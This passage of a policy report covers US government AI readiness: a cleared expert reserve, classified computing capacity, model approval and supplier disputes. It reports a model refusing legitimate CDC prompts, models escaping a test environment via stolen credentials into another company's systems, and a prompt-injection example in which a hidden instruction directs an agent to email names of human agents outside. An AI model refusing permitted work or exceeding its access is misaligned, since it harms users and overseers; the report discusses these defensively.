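The rules also apply after people leave government. A former employee may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a research programme, in which they took a substantial part as an official. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has interpreted this cautiously, telling its staff that anyone who works on such a matter for the government cannot work on it after returning to the university. A researcher might reasonably refuse to spend two weeks helping in an emergency if it meant abandoning a line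 of research.

Most of these personal restrictions do not apply to contractors' staff, although agencies must stop the contracting firm from gaining an unfair advantage in future bids. An engineer could thus face criminal penalties for giving advice as a temporary employee but few restrictions on giving the same advice as a contractor. An agency that chooses contracting for its speed should therefore write its own rules on shares and outside interests into the contract.

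### One candidate, two timelines

Suppose officials find a hidden trigger in an AI model that helps run the power grid. They want to hire an evaluator from an AI company, a US citizen who has no clearance and owns some restricted stock. The evaluator needs Top Secret access to see the intelligence about who planted the trigger. The table compares an agency that starts from nothing with one that hired and cleared the same person the year before.

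| Step | Starting from nothing | Prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Find the person and choose a route | Day 7 | Already done |
| Make a provisional offer, and start the clearance and ethics reviews | Day 30 | Day 1: check for conflicts in this case |
| Finish hiring | Days 90–180 | Already done |
| Receive an interim clearance, if the agency grants one | About day 120 | Not needed |
| Receive full clearance | Day 210 to day 395, or later | Already done |
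| Issue a badge, computer and accounts | Three weeks after clearance | Day 2: reactivate them |
| Begin work on the secret evidence | Day 231 to day 416, or later | Day 3 |

The hiring and clearance times come from the ranges above, and the other dates are assumptions. Even if everything goes well, the unprepared agency gets its evaluator more than seven months after the crisis begins. An interim clearance might bring that forward to the fifth month. A 60-day emergency appointment under Schedule A would expire long before a new Top Secret clearance arrived, so it suits people who already have clearances, or work that does not require one.

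Preparing in advance is fairly cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost just over $1 million. Paying them the top consultant rate for ten days of exercises would add about $1.25 million a year. The agency would also need secure workspace and staff to run the scheme. Investigators' time is probably scarcer than money, since reservists join the same clearance queue as permanent recruits.

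### Proposals for a reserve

IAPS proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, with a permanent office that would recruit experts from companies, universities, research centres and nonprofits, obtain their clearances and deal with possible conflicts of interest before any emergency. Members would keep their normal jobs and serve as special government employees when called. They would have job protection like that of military reservists and would train with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year. Former officials stressed the training because civilians from many institutions may not know who is in charge or what others expect of them.

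IAPS compares four places the corps could be based. The White House has prestige, but a new president might drop the scheme. The Department of Energy has many scientists and has long worked with outsiders, although emergency response is not its main job. Homeland Security has experience in emergency response, but several researchers at frontier AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it, citing its bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, arguably understands the technology best, but CAISI is small and already has a heavy workload.

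The choice of department also affects recruitment. If the best evaluators will not join a Homeland Security programme, that department's emergency powers will not make up for their absence. The Energy Department looks like a sensible compromise, provided other agencies can call on the reserve directly.

*After Mythos*, a later IAPS memo by Rosen and Covino, renewed the proposal after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It added a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats, which would meet when an AI incident passed a defined level of severity and could quickly call in experts from the corps. This would fill a gap in the original plan, since somebody has to decide when an incident is serious enough to pull experts away from dozens of employers.

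In June 2026, NSPM-11 gave the idea presidential backing. The White House told OPM's director to work with Homeland Security on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. They only had to "initiate efforts" to establish it by 3 October, so they could comply without enrolling anyone. The order does not specify the reserve's size, pay, clearance levels or who can call it up. One advantage of putting OPM in charge is that it could create the Schedule A category the reserve needs.

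The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, recruits cohorts of about 1,000 people for technical jobs lasting one or two years, with teams of 30 to 40 in most large agencies. Managers from the private sector lead the teams, and the agencies pay the salaries. OPM recruits centrally, so agencies don't each have to advertise and compete for the same people. The programme received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This suggests that many technical people would consider working for the government, although expressing interest did not commit them to accepting lower pay.

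Mahmood suggests that Congress give the Tech Force $50 million to cover a third of each member's salary. For 1,000 people, that implies average pay of about $150,000. He also proposes a part-time Tech Force Reserve, whose members could work up to 130 days a year as special government employees without leaving their companies. He would start with a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon to pay for members' work and clearances. Unlike the IAPS corps, which would wait for emergencies, this reserve could also help with ordinary projects. Regular work would keep members familiar with an agency's systems but use up days the agency might need in a crisis.

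### What exists now

The programmes that are visibly recruiting offer jobs of a year or more. *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems* (Curi, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OPM was advertising through the Tech Force for engineers to assess weaknesses in government systems and build AI-based defences. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had set a goal of recruiting 1,000 people from the technology sector by the end of the year. Curi does not say how many had been hired.

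The Pentagon's own scheme, War Force, offers young recruits two-year terms (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). It may help the department use AI, but its recruits are unlikely to replace a specialist who has spent years studying backdoors.

There is no public evidence that NSPM-11's reserve has enrolled or cleared anyone. Until it does, an agency in trouble must rely on its own staff, contractors, research centres and whatever help AI companies offer. The government may also have difficulty keeping the people it hires. Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and some had left by 2025.

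### Would reservists be available?

Employers may need their experts most when the government calls. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer will want its security engineers to stay and find out how. A university can also end an IPA loan at any time, and one academic told IAPS that colleagues struggle to get leave for such work even in normal times. Job protection would prevent an employer from dismissing a reservist, but the reservist might still feel that their colleagues needed them more.

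The number of outside experts a government can call on in a crisis depends partly on how many of their employers the crisis affects. Suppose a reserve has 60 evaluators, with ten from each of four AI companies and 20 from universities and research centres. A theft at one company might make its ten evaluators unavailable, leaving 50. A flaw in software that all four companies use might make all 40 company evaluators unavailable, leaving 20. A government that needs 15 evaluators would have enough in either case, but one that needs 30 would have enough only in the first.

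The reserve's managers should work out the smallest team that could handle an industry-wide emergency, then find at least that many people outside the frontier companies. They could also hold unannounced exercises to see how many members can report quickly. If only half can report within two days, the reserve needs twice as many members as an emergency requires. Competition for experts is a good reason to limit dependence on any one group of employers, but it does not defeat the case for a reserve. Without one, the government would face the same competition and would also have to start the experts' clearances from scratch.

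### Can company staff give impartial advice?

Conflicts of interest are harder to plan for. An engineer from the company whose model failed may know the most about the failure, but may also have the most to lose from explaining it honestly. An engineer from a rival company may gain if officials blame the model, and may see trade secrets during the investigation. Special government employee status makes it easier to bring in such people, but partly by letting them keep taking money from those companies.

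The NSA's reported arrangement with Anthropic raises a milder version of the problem in everyday work. Anthropic's engineers are well placed to help the agency use Mythos, but the agency should not rely on them to judge whether a competitor's model would do the job better. The agency could also become dependent on them, since a system that only the supplier's staff know how to run would be vulnerable if they left. The contract clauses in NSPM-11 may not remove that risk.

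Agencies can manage many conflicts of interest by limiting what company staff decide. An engineer from the model's developer can explain how the model works, reproduce a failure and draft a fix. Someone from a different employer should repeat the important tests, and permanent officials should decide who was at fault, whether to shut the model down and whether to buy it again. The agency can also keep rivals' confidential information in separate files and record which matters each person must avoid.

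These safeguards depend on a few permanent employees who can understand the evidence. An agency with no evaluator of its own would have little choice but to accept what the most persuasive company engineer told it. The case for a reserve is therefore weakest when a government uses the reserve to justify cutting technical staff.

An agency that has those few people does not have to wait for the national reserve. It can sign IPA agreements now with a university and a nonprofit, sponsor clearances for five or six of their researchers, and contract with a research centre that can provide more. It can then run a two-day exercise to check which of these experts show up when called.

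## Providing computing power on classified networks

Most of the world's AI chips sit in commercial data centres that agencies are not allowed to use for secret work. An ordinary customer can reach a frontier model over the internet, but an analyst on a classified network can only use a model installed on chips inside that network. Secret and Top Secret networks are also separate, so idle chips on one can't readily serve users on the other.

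Agencies store and analyse their most sensitive intelligence in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), sealed rooms that the government must accredit. The technicians who replace failed chips there need security clearances, which take time to obtain. The newest chips also need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. One rack of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly as much as 100 American homes. Older secure sites may not have enough power or the pipes for liquid cooling.

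### The shortage at the CIA and NSA

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times story from May 2026, gives the fullest public account of the problem. Current and former officials said the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified cloud networks because those versions need Grace Blackwell chips. The agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for buildings that could house the chips. New models also used more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two before.

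The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips and some of the infrastructure to support them, but Congress still had to agree. The administration was moving $800 million from other budgets to get some capacity sooner. Experts expected the agencies to need larger sums later. A White House spokesman declined to discuss the shortfall and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims".

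Even with immediate approval, the agencies would have had to wait. They run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. AWS and its competitors would have to build new data centres for the chips, since they cannot quickly convert commercial ones. The commercial market also had little computing power to spare. Anthropic had suffered outages and at times rationed its service at peak hours. The NSA would need a separate agreement with OpenAI as well as the chips, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

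Mythos offered a way around the shortage because it also works on the previous generation of chips, though it runs more efficiently on the new ones. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, let the NSA keep using it despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The officials did not explain the technical difference between Mythos and the newest versions of ChatGPT. In general, a model can run on older chips if its parameters fit in the combined memory of the linked chips and its developer has adapted the software. It will usually produce text more slowly, so the same number of users will need more machines. Agencies could also work on some problems on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. A question alone can reveal a lot, for example if an analyst asks how to jam a particular radar.

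Military commands had been short of chips for some time. In 2025 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 of Nvidia's older H100 chips for classified work. According to Mahmood, its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks. At the time, commercial companies were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of H100s.

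### What Congress has done since

On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $67.1 billion in extra defence money for 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) lists $12.1 billion of this as "Other Classified Programs". The spy agencies' $9 billion request could fit there, though the published request does not break the figure down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement to the Senate Appropriations Committee groups "advanced computing" with drones, satellites and cyber defence in a separate $11.6 billion category. The published lines for drones, satellites and cybersecurity add up to nearly that amount, so the computing is probably part of the $5.1 billion cybersecurity line, which is too small to contain the spy agencies' request. Several members of the House defence spending panel reportedly asked for more detail at a closed hearing on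 1 July.

The intelligence committees support more spending but have not published the amounts. In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed a bill that it said would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber work. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the amounts in a classified annex. The administration had requested $81.9 billion for the whole National Intelligence Program in 2027, so the chip request equals about 11% of a year's budget.

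In early December, the text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), included an Intelligence Authorization Act. Authorisation acts set policy and approve programmes, but agencies generally cannot spend until an appropriations act supplies the money. A draft of the 2027 defence appropriations act from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), dated 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, was still awaiting a committee vote. It is unclear whether the spy agencies have received any of the $9 billion.

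The Pentagon also wants $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing in 2027, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). FedScoop reported that a Pentagon official described this "AI Arsenal" plan as an investment in "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a request that may be part of the same plan. All of that $4.2 billion depends on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

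An agency could also end up with chips but no money to run models on them. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) criticizes the June request for having no dedicated funding for AI software when the accounts that pay for day-to-day operations were already tight.

### How many servers an agency needs

Before an agency asks for money, it should estimate how much text its staff will need a model to produce at the busiest time of day. The basic calculation is:

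**servers needed = (simultaneous users × tokens per second for each) ÷ (tokens per second from each server × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of a server's maximum output that the agency plans to use. Planning for 100% would leave no spare capacity for surges in demand or failed machines.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 analysts, of whom 2,000 are using a model at once. Each gets 50 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, so together they need 100,000 tokens per second. If a server with eight chips produces 5,000 tokens per second and the agency plans for 60% utilisation, it can count on 3,000 from each server. It therefore needs 34 servers.

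If each active analyst runs ten agents at once, the agency needs a million tokens per second and 334 servers. The agents can work while the analyst reads, attends a meeting or eats lunch, so reading speed no longer limits each analyst's demand. The table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

| Case | Tokens needed per second | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 active analysts with one conversation each | 100,000 | 34 |
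| The same, on older servers that run at half the speed | 100,000 | 67 |
| All 10,000 analysts active in a crisis | 500,000 | 167 |
| 2,000 active analysts with ten agents each | 1,000,000 | 334 |
| The same, but each agent spends half its time waiting for other software | 500,000 | 167 |
| All 10,000 analysts with ten agents each | 5,000,000 | 1,667 |

The figure of 5,000 tokens per second is plausible but uncertain. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, produced an average of about 14,800 tokens per second when writing answers. At that rate the agency would need 12 servers for conversations and 113 for agents, not counting the separate machines DeepSeek used to read users' questions and documents. But each DeepSeek user received only 20 to 22 tokens per second. A server can answer each user faster by handling fewer at once,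 but its total output falls. A frontier model may also need much more computation than DeepSeek's. If a server produced 1,000 tokens per second, the agency would need 167 servers for conversations and 1,667 for agents.

Because the range is so wide, the agency should measure the rate itself before it orders hundreds of machines. It should test the model it plans to install on documents as long as the ones its analysts read. The formula counts only the text a model writes, but an agent that searches intelligence reports or code may read far more than it writes. A test with short questions would make the servers look much faster than they will be in use.

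Separate networks further increase the number of servers needed. Suppose the 2,000 active analysts move between Secret and Top Secret work, with up to 1,500 on either network at its busiest. Each network then needs 25 servers, for a total of 50, although 34 would be enough if all the analysts could share one pool.

Central Command's 28 chips would fill three and a half servers. At the same assumed rate, those servers could support 210 people in conversation, or 21 people with ten agents each. Both numbers are far smaller than the command's staff.

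At an assumed price of $400,000 each, 34 servers would cost about $14 million and 334 about $134 million, not counting the building, electricity and staff. The models might cost more than the servers, so an agency that budgets only for servers could miss most of the total. At the public price of Mythos Preview, $125 per million tokens written, 100,000 tokens per second would cost $45,000 an hour, or $90 million over a year of 2,000 working hours. Ten agents per analyst would raise that to $900 million. A government contract might be much cheaper, and the public price covers the developer's machines as well as the model.

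### Where to put the servers

| Option | Cost | Delay | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned site | High at the start, since the agency pays for the building as well as the chips | Often years, including the time to get money from Congress | Can run any model that its developer agrees to install; the agency decides who uses the chips |
| Classified commercial cloud | The agency pays for what it uses, and the company pays for construction | Days or weeks if the company has free chips; otherwise the time it takes to build | Limited to the models and chips that the company offers at that classification level |
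| Shared national laboratory site | Several agencies and perhaps a company split the cost | Eighteen months would be fast | Could run the best models at large scale, but agencies must compete for time |
| Smaller model on existing chips | Lowest | Potentially weeks | Good enough for much routine work, weaker on the hardest tasks |

Agencies already use classified commercial cloud, so it is the obvious place to start. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for government customers. It expected to start construction in 2026, so most of this capacity will arrive too late to ease the present shortage. The total also includes GovCloud, which serves unclassified work, and Amazon did not specify in its announcement how much will go to Top Secret networks.

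Setting up a customer on an existing classified cloud is much faster than building one. In July AWS announced a service for defence contractors designed to cut the setup time for a Secret-level environment from months to days, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). A Pentagon official said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), another New York Times story. The official did not say whether this was on a classified network. These examples suggest that agencies can get new models quickly once they have suitable machines, which is a good reason to order capacity before choosing a model.

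The drawback is dependence on one supplier. AWS is offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits until October 2030 if they move work from their own machines to its cloud, and Amazon says the CIA will take part. This could save the agencies a lot of money, but the more data and software they move, the harder it will be to leave. An agency should ask what it would cost to move out when the credits expire.

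Competition from CoreWeave, which rents chips to large AI companies, may help. The company plans to put its cloud inside SCIFs with the contractor Leidos, which will handle accreditation and security. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes the main constraint as clearance rather than chips. The officials who complained of a chip shortage can also be right, because a company may own plenty of chips in buildings where no one may handle classified information.

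Government ownership gives an agency more control. It can keep the machines running if a cloud company raises its prices or has a dispute with the government, and it can decide which missions come first in a war. But Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, so a site that takes 18 months to build may open with chips that are a generation old. Unlike a cloud company, the agency cannot pass these on to less demanding customers. It should at least plan for more power and cooling than the first chips need. Local approval and oversight can also cause delays. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reported in June that the House defence spending bill would require scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases.

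An agency can reduce its need for all of these by giving routine work to a smaller model. Suppose a small model produces 20,000 tokens per second on each server, four times the rate in the example. If it handles 80% of the agents' work and the frontier model handles the rest, the agency needs 134 servers instead of 334. The small model is well suited to translation, sorting and first summaries. The hardest tasks, such as finding new software flaws, are better left to the frontier model, because a weaker model may miss what the agency is looking for.

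Spy agencies have a narrower choice of small models than companies do. Many open-weight models come from China, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would require agencies to remove from national security systems any product or service from Chinese companies on several government lists. Agencies would then have to rely on American or allied models, or pay a developer to install a smaller version of its commercial model.

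Combining these options makes sense for most agencies. They can start with a small model on the chips they have and rent classified cloud capacity for harder work, recording how much each group uses. After a few months they will know whether demand is steady enough to justify building their own site. An agency that waits for its own site before letting anyone use a model will have to guess how large the site should be.

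### A shared "AI factory" and the White House roadmap

Mahmood wants Congress to direct the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories, and the Pentagon to build or convert AI data centres for classified work. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others would share them. Large cloud companies would help build them, perhaps in return for a share of the ownership or revenue. Mahmood suggests at least 100,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, in facilities that could handle Top Secret compartmented information and keep out the most capable foreign spies. He thinks they might be ready within 18 months.

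His model for the scale and the partnership is Solstice, a data centre that the Energy Department is building with Nvidia and Oracle as part of its Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science and national security. The department is also gaining experience with classified cloud computing. In June its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, announced the first cloud with department-wide approval for secret nuclear data (*NNSA launches Secret/Restricted Data Enterprise Cloud Environment*, 2026). AWS worked with the agency on it, so a laboratory site and a commercial cloud may be less different than the terms suggest.

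On the assumptions above, 100,000 H100s would fill 12,500 servers and support 75,000 people running ten agents each, or about 37 agencies like the one in the example. At about 10 kilowatts a server, they would draw 125 megawatts before cooling, around a tenth of what Amazon plans to add. It would probably be some time before analysts alone could keep that many chips busy. Mahmood's case is stronger if agencies also use the site to adapt models with their own data and to run long jobs at night, such as scanning millions of lines of code.

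Sharing a computing site saves money because agencies are rarely all busy at once. Suppose five agencies each need 334 servers at their busiest but only 100 on average. Separate sites would require 1,670 servers, while a shared site might need only half as many if the busy periods fell on different days. In a war or a major cyberattack, however, all five agencies would need their maximum at the same time. A single large site would also be an attractive target for sabotage. Several medium-sized sites would cost more, but if one failed, the others could take on its work.

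The 18-month schedule looks optimistic. Mahmood points out that commercial builders have worked that fast, but most did not have to keep out foreign intelligence services or obtain accreditation for Top Secret work. The 18 months would also begin only after Congress had acted and the agencies had agreed on a site. An agency with an urgent need should not base its plans on this proposal.

The high-security facilities in NSPM-11's computing roadmap could include a shared site, but the memorandum does not require one. The White House told the president's science adviser and the head of OMB to write the roadmap with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA. The roadmap is supposed to give every part of the national security enterprise "adequate access" to advanced computing. It is unclear whether they met the deadline of 3 September.

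The memorandum does not define "adequate". A workable definition would be enough capacity on each network to cover an agency's busiest expected hour, with a stated allowance for AI agents and broken machines. The roadmap would also need to specify who gets the chips when there are too few. If the NSA is tracing an attack on the power grid while the military is planning an evacuation, someone must have the authority to suspend other agencies' work within minutes, and those agencies need to know in advance which of their jobs can wait.

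## Approving, connecting and replacing models

Before staff can use a model on an agency's chips, officials must buy it, approve it and connect it to the agency's data. A different office controls each step, and most of these offices can stop the process. If an agency loses access to the model, as parts of the US government did twice in 2026, it may have to repeat much of this work.

### From contract to daily use

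Anthropic's Claude has the best-documented path into government. Intelligence and defence agencies began using it in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work. In July, Anthropic and the Pentagon reached a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

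The Pentagon thus had Claude Gov four months before it signed that agreement. Buying through a contractor is often the quickest route, but it adds another company that can fail or withdraw.

The table shows the usual steps. The 18-month figure comes from Anthropic's own experience. The times for agency approval, data connection and user accounts are planning assumptions, because they vary greatly between agencies.

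| Step | Time | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Weeks under an existing contract; several months or more for a new one | Contracting officer, agency lawyers or the supplier |
| Facility clearance, for classified work | 18 months for Anthropic | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Security authorisation of the cloud service | Often a year or more by the traditional route; nothing if the service already has it | The assessors and the authorising body |
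| Agency approval for a particular use | About four weeks if the agency can reuse earlier evidence | The agency's authorising official |
| Installation | Days if suitable machines are ready | The cloud company or the network's operators |
| Connection to data | About six weeks for each major source | The office that owns the data, and privacy lawyers |
| User accounts and logging | About two weeks | The system's security officer |

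Civilian agencies normally buy cloud services authorised by the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration (GSA). Under the traditional route, an independent assessor tests the service against a long list of security controls, and other agencies can then reuse the results. The authorisation level is Low, Moderate or High, depending on how much harm a breach could do. An official in each agency must still sign an "authority to operate", accepting the remaining risk of a particular use. In 2025 GSA began testing a faster process with more automated checks. MeriTalk reported that by May 2026 the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, was prioritising moving frontier models through FedRAMP more quickly.

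The Pentagon has its own scale of impact levels, in which levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified information and level 6 covers Secret information. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants provisional authorisation to a cloud service, and the official responsible for each military system then decides whether to use the service. Intelligence agencies approve their own systems under rules from the Director of National Intelligence. One agency can accept another's evidence, but its own official may still ask for more.

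Suppose an agency can use an existing contract and an authorised service. If purchase and approval take four weeks each, installation one, data connection six and user accounts two, these steps take 17 weeks in sequence. If the agency does the data work while lawyers and security staff handle the purchase and approval, they take 11 weeks.

Security authorisation does not show that a model suits the job. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. A short trial with the agency's own prompts would probably have revealed the problem before staff relied on the model.

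### What scaffolding adds

A newly installed model has not been trained on the agency's records, and it does not learn from the questions people ask it. The scaffolding has to supply the records it needs for each question. If an analyst asks which ships visited a port last month, the scaffolding searches the agency's reports and adds the most relevant passages to the question. The model then drafts an answer with references, which the analyst can check against the original reports.

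A model produces only text, so it needs scaffolding to take any action. To query a database, for example, the model writes a request in a set format. The scaffolding checks the request, runs the query and returns the result. The agency can therefore enforce its rules in the scaffolding. If the scaffolding has no function for deleting files, the model cannot delete one, whatever it writes.

The search has to check the analyst's permissions before it passes any text to the model. If it checks only the finished answer, it may miss a secret that the model has paraphrased. Old databases often make this difficult because their access rules cover whole collections rather than single documents. The office that owns the data may reasonably refuse to connect it until someone has sorted the documents.

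The agency should log who asked each question, which documents the scaffolding retrieved, which tools it ran, what the model answered and which version of the model was used. It cannot leave this to the developer. Claude Gov assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. This protects the agency's secrets, but only the agency can then notice misuse or a run of bad answers. The logs reveal what analysts are investigating, so they need as much protection as the intelligence itself.

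### Identities and permissions for agents

The simplest way to connect an agent is to let it use the login of the person who started it. But then nobody can tell from the logs whether the person or the agent opened a file, and the agent can do everything the person can do, even if its task requires very little of that access.

Suppose an analyst who can read 40,000 reports and send email asks an AI agent to summarise 500 of the reports. An attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the 500 to search for the names of human agents and email them to an outside address. The AI agent might be able to do this if it uses the analyst's login. If it instead has its own account, which can read only the 500 reports and cannot send email, the worst it could do is write a bad summary.

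Each agent's account should therefore name the person responsible for it, cover only what the task requires and expire when the task ends. Security staff can then shut down a faulty agent without locking out its user. In the previous section's example of 2,000 analysts with ten agents each, the agency would have 20,000 agent accounts open at once, so software would have to create and cancel them. A person should still approve any action that is hard to reverse, such as changing a live system.

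An incident in July 2026 showed why instructions alone are not enough. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) blame the operators for not reliably enforcing any boundaries, and reject the popular description of the models as having "gone rogue". They recommend narrow credentials, separated networks, permissions the operator can revoke, and enough monitoring to detect a runaway process. Any organisation can take these precautions without owning a frontier model.

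### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The approvals Claude had received by August 2025 did not protect its users for long. That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

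On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to back down. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

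Hegseth argued that no company should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the security case in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also accused the company of seeking an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the Pentagon called to ask in real time.

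Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Many civilian agencies had no phase-out period in practice. After the president's order, GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency should do before it loses a model.

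### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two laws. Its case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, challenged a designation under a government-wide procurement law, according to a court filing (Anthropic, 2026). The California case concerned a separate designation under a law on military systems, as well as the orders from Trump and Hegseth.

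On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the actions challenged there. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The judges thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies but not on Pentagon contracts, MeriTalk reported. By the end of April the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and adopt Mythos, according to Axios.

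On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court also rejected much of the government's technical case. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly alter a model before delivery.

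On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision and held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. The decision did not overturn the California ruling, which concerned a different law.

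On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, and the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

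An agency choosing a supplier has little reason to fear that the developer will alter a deployed model in wartime if the developer has no access to the machines, because the model does not change on its own. The next version of any developer's model could contain something unwelcome, which is a reason to test each version before installing it. A developer can also refuse to sell the next version, and an agency that depends on that company alone could then fall behind even though its current model still works. That is a good reason to keep several suppliers, whether or not the Pentagon's label survives.

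### The June restrictions

The government caused the next loss of access. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that officials had reportedly learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly identify foreign users, especially those working legally in the United States, so it switched the models off for everyone.

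Some NSA analysts then learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, wrote that the NSA's red teams, which test security by trying to break into systems, no longer had Mythos. Their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. A record of which model version each team uses, under what agreement and on whose machines, would help an agency know which work will stop when an agreement lapses.

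The government relaxed the restrictions within weeks. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. It is unclear whether or when every affected NSA team regained Mythos 5.

### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

A week before the June restrictions, NSPM-11 had set out to protect agencies from losing a model, but only when a company or adversary caused the loss. Its assurance pillar covers the power to prevent a system's use, disable it or change it, and agencies can enforce the pillar through contract clauses "or other means".

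Where the model runs may matter more than the contract clause, which lets the government seek a remedy after a company switches off a system but does not keep the system running. If the agency reaches a model through the developer's own service, the developer can always cut the connection. If the agency installs a copy in a classified commercial cloud, the developer may be unable to cut it off, but the cloud company probably can. Only a copy on machines that the government controls comes close to meeting the rule in full. Agencies that cannot afford one should at least negotiate a notice period and the right to keep using an old version while they test its replacement.

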